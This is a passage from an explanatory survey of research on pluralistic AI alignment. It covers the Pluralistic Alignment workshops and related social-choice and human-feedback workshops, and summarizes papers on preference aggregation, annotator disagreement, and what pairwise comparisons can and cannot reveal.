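In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) draw on sociology to argue that the three forms neglect how perspectives arise. A doctor, a hospital administrator and a patient advocate have different duties, kinds of evidence and degrees of authority as well as different opinions, and a list of reasonable answers hides these differences. Steering treats a conflict of values as a setting to adjust, but the parties may need to argue it out. Matching a population can reproduce the inequalities that shaped its opinions, and someone must first decide who belongs to it.

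Their example is a patient whose chronic pain is getting worse. The earliest specialist appointment is in six weeks, and the patient can't afford more time off work. Three separate opinions about whether to wait would be of little help. In the proposed system, a clinical role, a patient-advocacy role and an institutional role each make a recommendation and respond to the others. An explicit rule then combines their arguments:

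1. Clinical risk takes priority if there is evidence of potential harm.
2. The burden on the patient influences the choice among acceptable options.
3. The clinic's policies and resources limit which options are available.

The system might advise the patient to ask the clinic for a reassessment and suggest ways to miss less work. It would also record the discussion so that others could inspect and challenge the result.

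This is a better answer than a list, and it suits agents because it ends in one recommendation. But the three-part rule is itself a collective decision. If the patient's burden took priority over clinical risk, the same discussion could end with advice to wait. A model playing a patient advocate would also have no mandate from patients. Ratto and colleagues call selecting the roles a governance decision, and say that weighting different groups requires policy choices. They leave building and testing the system to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the simulated roles would produce the arguments that real doctors and patients make.

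## The Pluralistic Alignment workshops of 2024 and 2026

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop took place in Vancouver on December 14, 2024, ten months after the roadmap appeared. It was a one-day meeting at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the conference accepted 56 of 204 workshop proposals that year. The workshop's abstract in the NeurIPS program describes existing alignment methods as insufficient for conflicting values and proposes borrowing from "governance and consensus-building practices".

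The keynote speakers included Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who had worked on jury learning; Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines; and the philosopher Seth Lazar. According to Lazar's research group at the Australian National University, Lazar's talk was about the philosophical foundations for pluralistic alignment. Some authors gave short talks about their papers, and others presented posters.

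NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page lists 42 groups of authors. It leaves out at least two single-author papers, so the workshop had at least 44 papers. NeurIPS doesn't say how many researchers submitted papers.

The workshop apparently did not run in 2025, since the ICML program lists the 2026 meeting as the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*. But a NeurIPS tutorial in December 2025 included a 35-minute part called *Pluralistic and Collective Alignment* (Gordon, 2025).

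The second workshop took place in Seoul on July 11, 2026. The schedule on the workshop's site listed four keynotes, a panel and a 90-minute poster session. The speakers were Alice Oh of KAIST, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, Mitchell Gordon of MIT and Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia. The organizers mention a "high volume of submissions" without giving a number. Because of this volume, they required every submission to have an author who would review other papers.

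### The people behind the workshops

Several of the roadmap's co-authors helped organize the workshops. Gordon was an organizer in 2024 and a speaker in 2026, when Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang were among the organizers. Four of the nine organizers in 2024 returned in 2026: Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Dongyeop Kang and Amy Zhang.

The papers came from a much wider group. Jared Moore and Yejin Choi are the only co-authors of the roadmap on the papers that NeurIPS lists for 2024, and they appear on four of them. The workshop was therefore more than an outlet for one team's framework, although people close to the framework chose what to invite.

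### The range of papers in 2024

The list below groups 14 of the 2024 papers by main contribution, counting each paper once. The papers are not a random sample, so the list shows the range of approaches but not how common each one was.

- Social choice and other ways of combining preferences (four papers): Qiu's work on representative samples, *Policy Aggregation*, the paper on temporal pluralism by Klassen and colleagues, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine), which contrasts utilitarian and contractualist approaches.
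- Personalized rewards (two): PAL, by Chen and colleagues, and the latent-variable method of Poddar and colleagues.
- Multi-objective reinforcement learning (two): an overview by Vamplew and colleagues, and *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), which uses the technique to adjust to changing preferences.
- Preference data (two): the study of annotators' disagreements by Zhang and colleagues, and *PersonalLLM* (Zollo and colleagues, 2024), which simulates varied users with existing reward models.
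- Frameworks and taxonomies (two): Kasirzadeh's analysis of value pluralism, and *Model Plurality* (Lu and Van Kleek, 2024), which examines the incentives that keep AI models alike.
- Democratic process (one): the "democracy levels" of Ovadya and colleagues.
- Simulated deliberation (one): *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak), software in which language models discuss a task, sometimes in the role of particular people, and a moderator summarizes the discussion.

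The boundaries are debatable. For example, temporal pluralism could count as a framework, and *PersonalLLM* as work on personalization. Moving either paper would still leave social choice with at least three of the 14.

### Learning the majority's view from a sample

A developer who uses RLHF collects a limited number of people's choices about a limited number of responses, then trains a model that will answer many more people on many more topics. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024), which NeurIPS lists as a contributed talk at the workshop, examines when such a sample is enough. Qiu treats RLHF as one case of representation, alongside juries that decide for the public and boards that decide for shareholders.

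In Qiu's model, people rank the possible outcomes of many issues. Each item in a sample is one random person's ranking on one random issue, and important issues come up more often. From this sample, a rule has to produce a collective ranking for every issue, including those missing from it. The rule can only choose from a limited set of combinations of rankings, which Qiu calls the candidate space. For a language model, the candidate space is the set of policies the model could learn.

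This limit can change the result. Suppose 54% of people want short answers to coding questions and 30% want short answers to medical questions, and the two issues are equally important. Qiu scores a combination of positions by averaging the share of people who agree with it on each issue. Short coding answers and long medical ones would score (54% + 70%)/2 = 62%. If training can only make the model brief everywhere or detailed everywhere, the scores are 42% and 58%. The best available model then gives detailed coding answers, even though most people want short ones.

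Qiu's version of majority vote picks the combination with the highest agreement in the sample. For issues with two outcomes, every combination's score in the sample will be within ε of its true score, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample size is at least

(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the candidate space. The VC dimension is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. In the example, d is 2 if the model can treat coding and medical questions differently, and 1 if it has to treat them alike. Halving the permitted error ε requires slightly more than four times as many samples.

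Majority vote therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best combination. The winner's true score is at most ε below its sample score, which is at least as high as the sample score of the truly best combination. The best combination's sample score is at most ε below its own true score. In the example, the two available models differ by 16 percentage points, so a sample accurate to within 7 points would be enough to identify the better one.

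The formula is less useful for choosing the size of a real dataset. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows with its number of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters could require billions of comparisons or more. Community Alignment, the dataset by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, has 233,319 comparisons. Large networks usually learn from far less data than such bounds imply, because the bounds cover the worst case.

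When issues have three or more outcomes, Qiu proves results similar to Arrow's theorem. If every combination of rankings is available, no rule based on a sample can satisfy probabilistic versions of all three of these conditions: respect for unanimous preferences, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and convergence, which roughly means that the result stabilizes as the sample grows. For example, a rule that copies one randomly sampled person's ranking on each issue would respect unanimity and ignore irrelevant alternatives, but its results would remain random however large the sample became.

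A further theorem, on restricted candidate spaces, shows that the conflict arises when at least one issue has a certain cyclic structure, and that this condition is also necessary in a precise sense. Arrow's original setting is the special case in which every issue has that structure.

Qiu describes the results on sampling as mainly conceptual, since the techniques are well known in other fields. The results help to separate sampling error from the problem of protecting minorities, which are easy to confuse. A larger sample makes the estimate of majority opinion more accurate, but even with a perfect sample, a group outvoted on every issue would never get its way.

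### Rating the process instead of the model

In another contributed talk, *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for rating how democratically an organization makes decisions in a given domain. It draws on deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss an issue before they decide. They intend it as a set of milestones, a guide for organizations that need more legitimacy, and a scoring guide for outsiders who want to hold AI companies to account.

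A company could decide alone whether its chatbot should name the winner of a disputed election, ask a citizens' panel for advice, or commit to following the panel's decision. All three procedures could produce the same chatbot, so testing its answers would not reveal which one the company used. Rating each domain separately also makes sense, because a company might give the public a say over political answers but not over how it uses personal data.

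Such a framework could help outsiders judge how a company makes the choices that the roadmap leaves open, though it cannot establish that a decision is good. A revised version of the proposal appeared as a position paper at ICML in 2025.

Kasirzadeh, one of its co-authors, also wrote *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024). The paper warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a minor form of pluralism hides an approach that promotes a single set of values. For instance, a chatbot might let users choose between a formal and a casual tone but always give the same view on abortion. Kasirzadeh proposes that developers publish "value cards" showing which components of pluralism they have adopted.

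In a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh explains that developers make choices at two levels, the first of which is deciding what they mean by values. A developer that trains for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty has already made this choice before it asks anyone to compare two responses. Even a perfectly representative jury would then judge by the developer's criteria.

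Kasirzadeh also argues that treating pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralism itself, which denies that there is a single correct approach. This conclusion is too strong if it applies to every developer. Someone can believe that a chatbot with millions of users should accommodate different values without believing that every church, school or family should do so. The warning about value-washing doesn't depend on this argument and is more useful in practice.

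### Keeping objectives separate during training

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize one number. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single number may be inadequate when values or stakeholders conflict. They review an alternative in which the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. Each objective can be a value, such as safety, or the interests of one group.

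A simple case shows what a single number can miss. Suppose an agent controls access to a street, and its options have the following value for two groups:

| Option | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Always closed to cars | 1 | 0 |
| Always open to cars | 0 | 1 |
| Closed at weekends | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A developer could combine the two values into one reward by giving the groups weights that add up to 1. The weekend closure then scores 0.45 whatever the weights are. One of the other options always scores at least 0.5, because at least one group has half the weight or more. Training on a weighted sum will therefore never favor the compromise.

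If the values stay separate, the developer can combine them in other ways, such as scoring each option by its value to the worse-off group. The weekend closure then scores 0.45 and the other two options score 0. The developer also has to decide how to treat chance. A coin flip between "always closed" and "always open" gives each group an average of 0.5. If the developer averages before taking the minimum, the coin flip beats the weekend closure, even though one group is certain to end up with nothing. If the developer takes the minimum for each outcome before averaging, the coin flip scores 0 and the weekend closure wins.

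Multi-objective learning therefore still requires a collective choice, but it lets people make that choice after training. A city could compare how several trained policies would affect pedestrians and drivers, then vote on them. With a weighted sum, somebody has to set the weights before anyone has seen the results, and some compromises are ruled out from the start.

The approach becomes harder to use as the number of objectives grows. People can plot the trade-off between two groups on a chart, but a thousand stakeholders with separate rewards would produce too many reasonable policies for anyone to inspect. Developers would have to combine people into groups first, which again raises the problem of minorities within groups.

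### How much room social choice had

Neither workshop's abstract mentions social choice or voting. The 2026 call for papers lists 14 suggested topics under six headings. One topic, under social sciences, is "methods for achieving consensus and different forms of aggregation". Another, under policy studies, is democratic processes for bringing diverse values into AI systems. The three machine learning topics are training methods, disagreement among annotators, and evaluation.

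The list doesn't exclude anything, since the organizers welcomed all relevant work, and in 2024 social choice had a contributed talk and several papers. But classing aggregation as social science is a little misleading, since training a reward model already involves a voting rule. A machine learning researcher who thinks aggregation belongs to another field may never examine that rule.

*Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Conitzer and colleagues, notes that computational social choice has had its own workshop every two years since 2006. Little work had connected the field with the alignment of modern AI systems by then.

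The Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI) series, which began in Berkeley in 2023, has tried to make that connection. It met again in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024, at the AAMAS conference in May 2025 and in Paris in February 2026. Conitzer, Heitzig and Holliday organized the Berkeley, Santiago and Paris meetings. Heitzig (2024), in *Save the date 19+20 October*, gives about 40 registered participants for Santiago, fewer than the number of papers at the Vancouver workshop.

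SCaLA, the Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms, is broader. Its second edition was held in Montreal in 2025 (Armstrong, 2025, *Deadline Extension and Final Call for Papers*) and its third in Bremen in 2026. Its organizers want work that applies machine learning to social choice, such as neural networks that learn better voting rules, and work that does the reverse, such as voting rules that combine the predictions of several models. SCaLA-26's *About the Workshop* page lists more than 30 topics, one of which is RLHF.

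| Workshop | Host conference | Place of social choice in the call or abstract |
|---|---|---|
| SC4AI, October 2024 | ECAI, Santiago de Compostela | The main subject, including RLHF with collective feedback |
| Pluralistic Alignment, December 2024 | NeurIPS, Vancouver | Not named, but the abstract mentions consensus-building |
| Pluralistic Alignment, July 2026 | ICML, Seoul | Aggregation is one of 14 suggested topics |
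| SCaLA, August 2026 | IJCAI, Bremen | Required in every paper, together with machine learning |

The calls for the SC4AI meetings in 2024 and 2026 also include "standardization vs individualization", which is close to the choice between one model for everyone and a steerable one. The 2026 call, Holliday's *Call for Submissions* (2025), adds approaches to AI safety based on economic theory. The two communities overlap much more in subject matter than in leadership. No organizer of the Pluralistic Alignment workshops helped organize SC4AI in 2023, 2024 or 2026, or SCaLA in 2026. Mattei's *Call for Papers* lists the SCaLA committee.

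Some researchers do work across the two communities. Ariel Procaccia, a specialist in social choice, co-wrote *Policy Aggregation*, and Qiu's paper cites Conitzer and colleagues, Mishra, and Ge and colleagues as related work. Rachel Freedman, who co-wrote the paper by Conitzer and colleagues, has since adopted the other community's vocabulary. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Freedman combines pluralistic alignment with voting rules and calls the result "a pipeline for dynamic artificial democracy".

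### What workshop papers can show

Papers at the 2026 workshop were non-archival, meaning that acceptance didn't count as formal publication and authors could still publish the work elsewhere. The organizers invited unfinished work and position papers as well as complete studies. They planned at least three reviews per paper but allowed only two weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. Acceptance therefore suggests that reviewers found a paper relevant and worth discussing, but it is only weak evidence that the paper's results are correct.

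The same paper can also appear at several workshops. Chen and colleagues presented PAL at five NeurIPS workshops and two ICML workshops in 2024, before a version with a new title and an additional author appeared at ICLR in 2025. Measuring the field's growth by adding up workshop papers would count PAL seven times. Papers can change a good deal between versions, too. On the NeurIPS site, Kasirzadeh's paper is titled *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, and its abstract describes a five-part framework that includes aggregation and legitimacy. The later abstract has a different title and emphasizes value-washing instead.

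Workshop papers show what researchers were trying at a particular time, often a year or so before the work reaches a conference. The 2024 papers already covered personalized rewards, voting over policies and democratic oversight of companies. They can't show which approach works best, because each team chooses its own data and measures. A shared test would help researchers compare approaches. ACL's call for papers for another 2026 workshop, the First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs, includes an archival track and a shared task on evaluating language models' values and moral reasoning in everyday and adversarial situations.

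## The human-feedback workshops and the limits of pairwise comparisons

A few months before the first Pluralistic Alignment workshop, ICML hosted a workshop on the narrower question of what people's choices between answers reveal about what they want. The workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment took place in Vienna on July 26, 2024, and a second edition followed in Vancouver on July 18, 2025.

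The site for ICML's 2024 workshop lists three assumptions that alignment methods typically make about the people who give feedback:

- **They choose rationally.** This allows for some mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes pick the answer they like less, but only by chance, and less often as the gap between the answers grows.
- **Their feedback is unbiased.** Their mistakes don't lean in one direction, such as toward longer or more flattering answers.
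- **They give similar feedback and have similar opinions.**

Only the assumption that people have similar opinions concerns pluralism. Bias is a different problem from disagreement, since people with identical values can make biased choices and perfectly rational people can disagree. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. Someone who keeps choosing the longer answer may want more detail, or may mistake length for accuracy. A developer who treats a taste for detail as a bias will train the model to ignore a real preference, while one who treats the bias as a taste will reward padding.

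### The place of social choice

| | Vienna, 2024 | Vancouver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers | Christos Dimitrakakis, Thomas Kleine Buening, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Aadirupa Saha, Harshit Sikchi, Lirong Xia | Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Thomas Kleine Buening, Andreas Krause, Belen Martin Urcelay, Maria Teresa Parreira |
| Invited speakers | Ariel Procaccia, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Tracy Liu, David Lindner | Matthew Luebbers, Gillian Hadfield, Valentina Pyatkin, Natasha Jaques |
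| Panel | Daniele Calandriello, Adam Gleave, Rin Metcalf Susa, David Krueger | Stephen Casper, Yilun Zhou, Goran Radanovic, Natasha Jaques |

Social choice was more prominent in 2024. Xia and Procaccia both specialize in it, and the overview on ICML's *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* page lists computational social choice first among the disciplines the organizers wanted to bring in. The overview on the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* page instead lists machine learning, cognitive science, behavioral psychology and economics.

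The 2025 call for papers still listed the field among ten topics, and the posters included *Selective Preference Aggregation* and a paper co-written by Heitzig and Holliday, who run the SC4AI workshops. Pluralism also became more prominent. Jaques spoke on personalization and pluralistic alignment, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues presented their Community Alignment dataset.

There was apparently no third edition in 2026. The organizers announced the second workshop on the 2024 site, but they haven't announced another on the 2025 site. ICML (2026) accepted 44 workshops that year, and at least one, on epistemic intelligence, included a paper on what disagreement in preference data means.

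### Annotators who cannot judge the answer

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a paper at the 2024 workshop, concerns feedback from people whose choices don't match their values. An annotator may want accurate answers but lack the knowledge or time to check them. Reward models trained on such choices often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness.

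Developers can respond by asking only easy questions, giving annotators an AI assistant, or relying mostly on AI feedback. The paper instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well each annotator's choices are likely to match their true preferences. A simple version multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by a reliability between 0 and 1. If an accurate answer leads by 3 points, experts with a reliability of 1 choose it 95% of the time, and people with a reliability of 0.2 choose it 65% of the time. A standard reward model fitted to the 65–35 split would infer a lead of only 0.6 points, while the adjusted model would recover all 3.

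In the paper's test, where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factuality than models from existing methods did. The simple version above would not be enough when most annotators share a bias. If 65% choose a false answer because it sounds confident, assuming low reliability makes that answer's inferred lead even larger.

The approach also needs a standard for judging reliability. A pharmacist is a more reliable judge of a drug dosage than most people, but nobody has comparable authority on whether abortion is acceptable. A developer who treated one side as unreliable on that question would be removing inconvenient opinions in the name of correcting errors, as Conitzer and colleagues feared.

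### Why annotators disagree

Most disagreements in ordinary chatbot data don't come from errors. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. The percentages for these causes add up to more than 100 because one pair of responses can divide people for several reasons.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
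| Task | Unclear prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other plays the part | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two levels of technical detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
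| Refusals | Safety | Whether to suggest ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and made-up content | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

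Refusals, the class closest to moral disagreement, were a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2. One likely reason is that MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. The share of disagreement that concerns values therefore depends partly on which prompts the developer chooses.

Pyatkin, who co-wrote the study, discussed its findings at the 2025 workshop. The abstract of Pyatkin's talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, attributes much of the divergence among annotators to "pluralistic viewpoints" rather than annotation error. That phrase is generous for a disagreement about word counts, but a majority vote still discards real information. The talk also proposed sending some comparisons to human annotators and others to AI ones, though the study suggests caution about which ones go to the AI.

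Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of responses from MultiPref. It picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request, the judge favored the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For unclear prompts, it gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for answers that asked the user to clarify.

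These habits affect published benchmarks. The researchers examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, and found 21 where people disagreed over whether the model should comply. The judge preferred the complying response every time. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. This would stop a benchmark from penalizing a cautious model for a defensible policy, but measuring how models handle contested requests would still require a separate test.

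Their own reward model handles disagreement better because it learns from more than a choice between two options. Like distributional preference learning, it gives each response a mean score and a spread. If two scores differ by less than 0.5, it predicts a tie. If they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, it predicts that an annotator will call one response slightly better, and above that, significantly better. When two responses have the same mean and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of annotators will report a tie and almost none will see a significant difference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 20% will report a tie and 45% will find one response significantly better, split evenly between the two responses.

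Given one contested pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, even this model identified the contested one only 62% of the time. But it outperformed Bradley-Terry, which suggests that the extra labels contain information that forced choices don't.

### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what a forced choice hides. They describe the answers to a question with three numbers:

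- **μ** is the overall lean, the share who choose A minus the share who choose B.
- **τ** is persistent disagreement, or how much people's own average answers differ from one another.
- **α** is the share of responses that would be neither A nor B if the question allowed it.

If each person answers once, anonymously, and has to choose, the data reveal only μ. At μ = 0, people could be in any of these situations:

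| | Two different people disagree | The same person, asked twice, gives different answers | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with fixed views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Uneven splits are just as ambiguous. The 54–46 split on abortion would also appear if 8% of people preferred answer A and the other 92% had no preference and picked at random, adding 46% to each side. That explanation is absurd for abortion, but it could explain the same split between two versions of a travel tip. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that researchers should establish whether annotations measure real preferences before they ask how to combine them.

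Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same person twice reveals τ, which is twice the difference between the first two columns of the table. Allowing people to abstain reveals α. A developer who knows both can ask for more information if many people have no preference, personalize if people have lasting differences, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise.

In simulations with 512 single answers per question, adding at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with abstention was enough to choose reliably. The theoretical guarantee requires far more data, about 36,000 single answers and 9,000 repeated pairs for 95% confidence on one question with the gaps used in the simulations.

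The simulations also assume that a person's two answers are independent apart from their underlying views. People may remember what they said and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make indifference look like a firm preference. People with no preference may also favor the longer response or the one on the left instead of choosing each equally often.

### What two answers from one person add

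The results on distortion show that anonymous choices can also fail to show which answer is better for people on average, because a few strong preferences can cancel out many weak ones. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude that average reward cannot be learned from anonymous preferences.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more positive result under stronger assumptions. In their model, each response has a list of features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Everyone's weights have the same overall size, so no one's preferences are stronger overall than anyone else's. The developer can also construct a pair of responses that differ in any combination of features. Under these assumptions, asking each person for one comparison is enough to find the response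 with the highest average utility, provided the comparisons cover many different pairs.

One comparison per person is not enough to learn how utility is distributed across a population. Suppose that in one town, half the people love detailed answers, half hate them, and nobody cares much about formality. In another town, people are split over formality and hardly care about detail. Every comparison divides both towns evenly, so one comparison per person can't tell the towns apart. Every response also has an average utility of about zero in both. But a very detailed answer delights half of the first town and annoys the other half, while the second town barely reacts. A welfare function that penalizes inequality would therefore treat the two towns differently.

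Asking each person two questions can distinguish the town divided over detail from the town divided over formality. The developer first offers a choice between a plain answer and one that is much more detailed and slightly more formal, then between the same plain answer and one that is much more detailed and slightly less formal. People in the town divided over detail pick the detailed answer both times or neither time, while everyone in the town divided over formality picks it exactly once.

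Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of tastes, not just its spread. With only one comparison each, the answers of people with exactly opposite tastes always cancel out, which hides any feature of the population that would stay the same if everyone's tastes were reversed. Every such feature is a combination of products of two quantities that don't cancel, and the developer can estimate each product from two answers by the same person.

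Asking each person one question is also enough if the question is about how strong their preference is. Half the people in the town divided over detail would say that a detailed answer is much better than a plain one, while hardly anyone in the other town would. Halpern and colleagues describe two other options in their survey. One is to ask people to choose the best of three responses. The other is to record how long people take to decide, which can indicate how strong their preference is.

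These results concern what developers could learn in principle. Real tastes may not be weighted sums of features, and generating two answers that differ in exactly the right way is a separate engineering problem. Still, developers can easily apply one lesson, which is to keep the identifiers that link each person's answers, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

### When a concern for equality leaves no trace

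In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study conflicts among one person's priorities for how an automated system should behave. Some of these priorities concern the system's decisions as a whole. A question about a single decision can fail to reveal them at all, so collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't always help.

Their example has two equally valuable goods and two recipients, here called Ann and Ben. A rule decides who gets each good. Suppose the person answering gives equality 90% of the weight and family loyalty 10%, and is related to Ann.

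| Good 1 | Good 2 | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ann | Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer asks who should get good 1. Equality is a reason to choose Ben if Ann is getting good 2, and an equally strong reason to choose Ann if Ben is getting it. The question doesn't mention good 2, so for someone who weighs both possibilities equally, these reasons cancel out and family loyalty decides the answer in favor of Ann. The same happens when the developer asks about good 2. The developer concludes that Ann should get everything, a rule worth 0.10 to this person, who could have had one worth 0.95.

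Flanigan and Si prove that no learning method can fix this using comparisons of single decisions. When a priority balances out perfectly, as equality does here, removing it changes only how strongly the remaining priorities affect the answers. A learner can't distinguish that from a change in how consistently the person answers. Even unlimited data would therefore be compatible with almost any weight on equality.

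Pairwise comparisons can also reflect a priority in a way that misleads a learner. Suppose the person wants Ann to get 60% of the goods and Ben 40%, and scores a rule by the negative of the sum of squared deviations from those shares. Giving them one good each scores −0.02, giving both to Ann scores −0.32, and giving both to Ben scores −0.72. If Ben gets good 2, giving good 1 to Ann rather than Ben improves the score by 0.70. If Ann gets good 2, giving good 1 to Ben rather than Ann improves it by 0.30. Averaged over the two cases, the person's preferences favor Ann for each good. A standard learner therefore gives her both, although one good each is much closer to the 60–40 split.

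The proof depends on people weighing every possible background equally. Some would instead ask who is getting the other good, or assume that the rule is already fair elsewhere. In so small a case, asking about both goods at once would also fix the failure, but real systems make far too many decisions for that. Flanigan and Si suggest having people first state their priorities in words, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons, but they leave the method to future work.

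The same problem could affect chatbots. An annotator may want a model to be equally critical of both main political parties. Whether the model should soften an answer about a Democratic senator then depends on how it answers the same question about a Republican. RLHF annotators usually compare answers to one prompt at a time, so their choices may never show that they care about this balance.

### Torn or indifferent

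Flanigan and Si also distinguish two reasons a person might struggle to choose. Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. Someone whose priorities give 0.50 in favor of one answer and 0.45 in favor of the other is torn, while someone whose priorities give 0.05 and 0 is nearly indifferent. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same behavior from both people.

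Some evidence suggests that people are often torn when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si analyzed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People choosing between two chatbot answers are probably torn much less often.

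In simulations, forcing undecided people to choose sometimes made the learned priorities much less accurate, depending on the measure. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when they didn't say whether they were torn or indifferent. For pluralism, that distinction may matter more than asking fewer questions. An indifferent person will accept either answer, but someone torn over abortion may be better served by an answer that takes both sides seriously.
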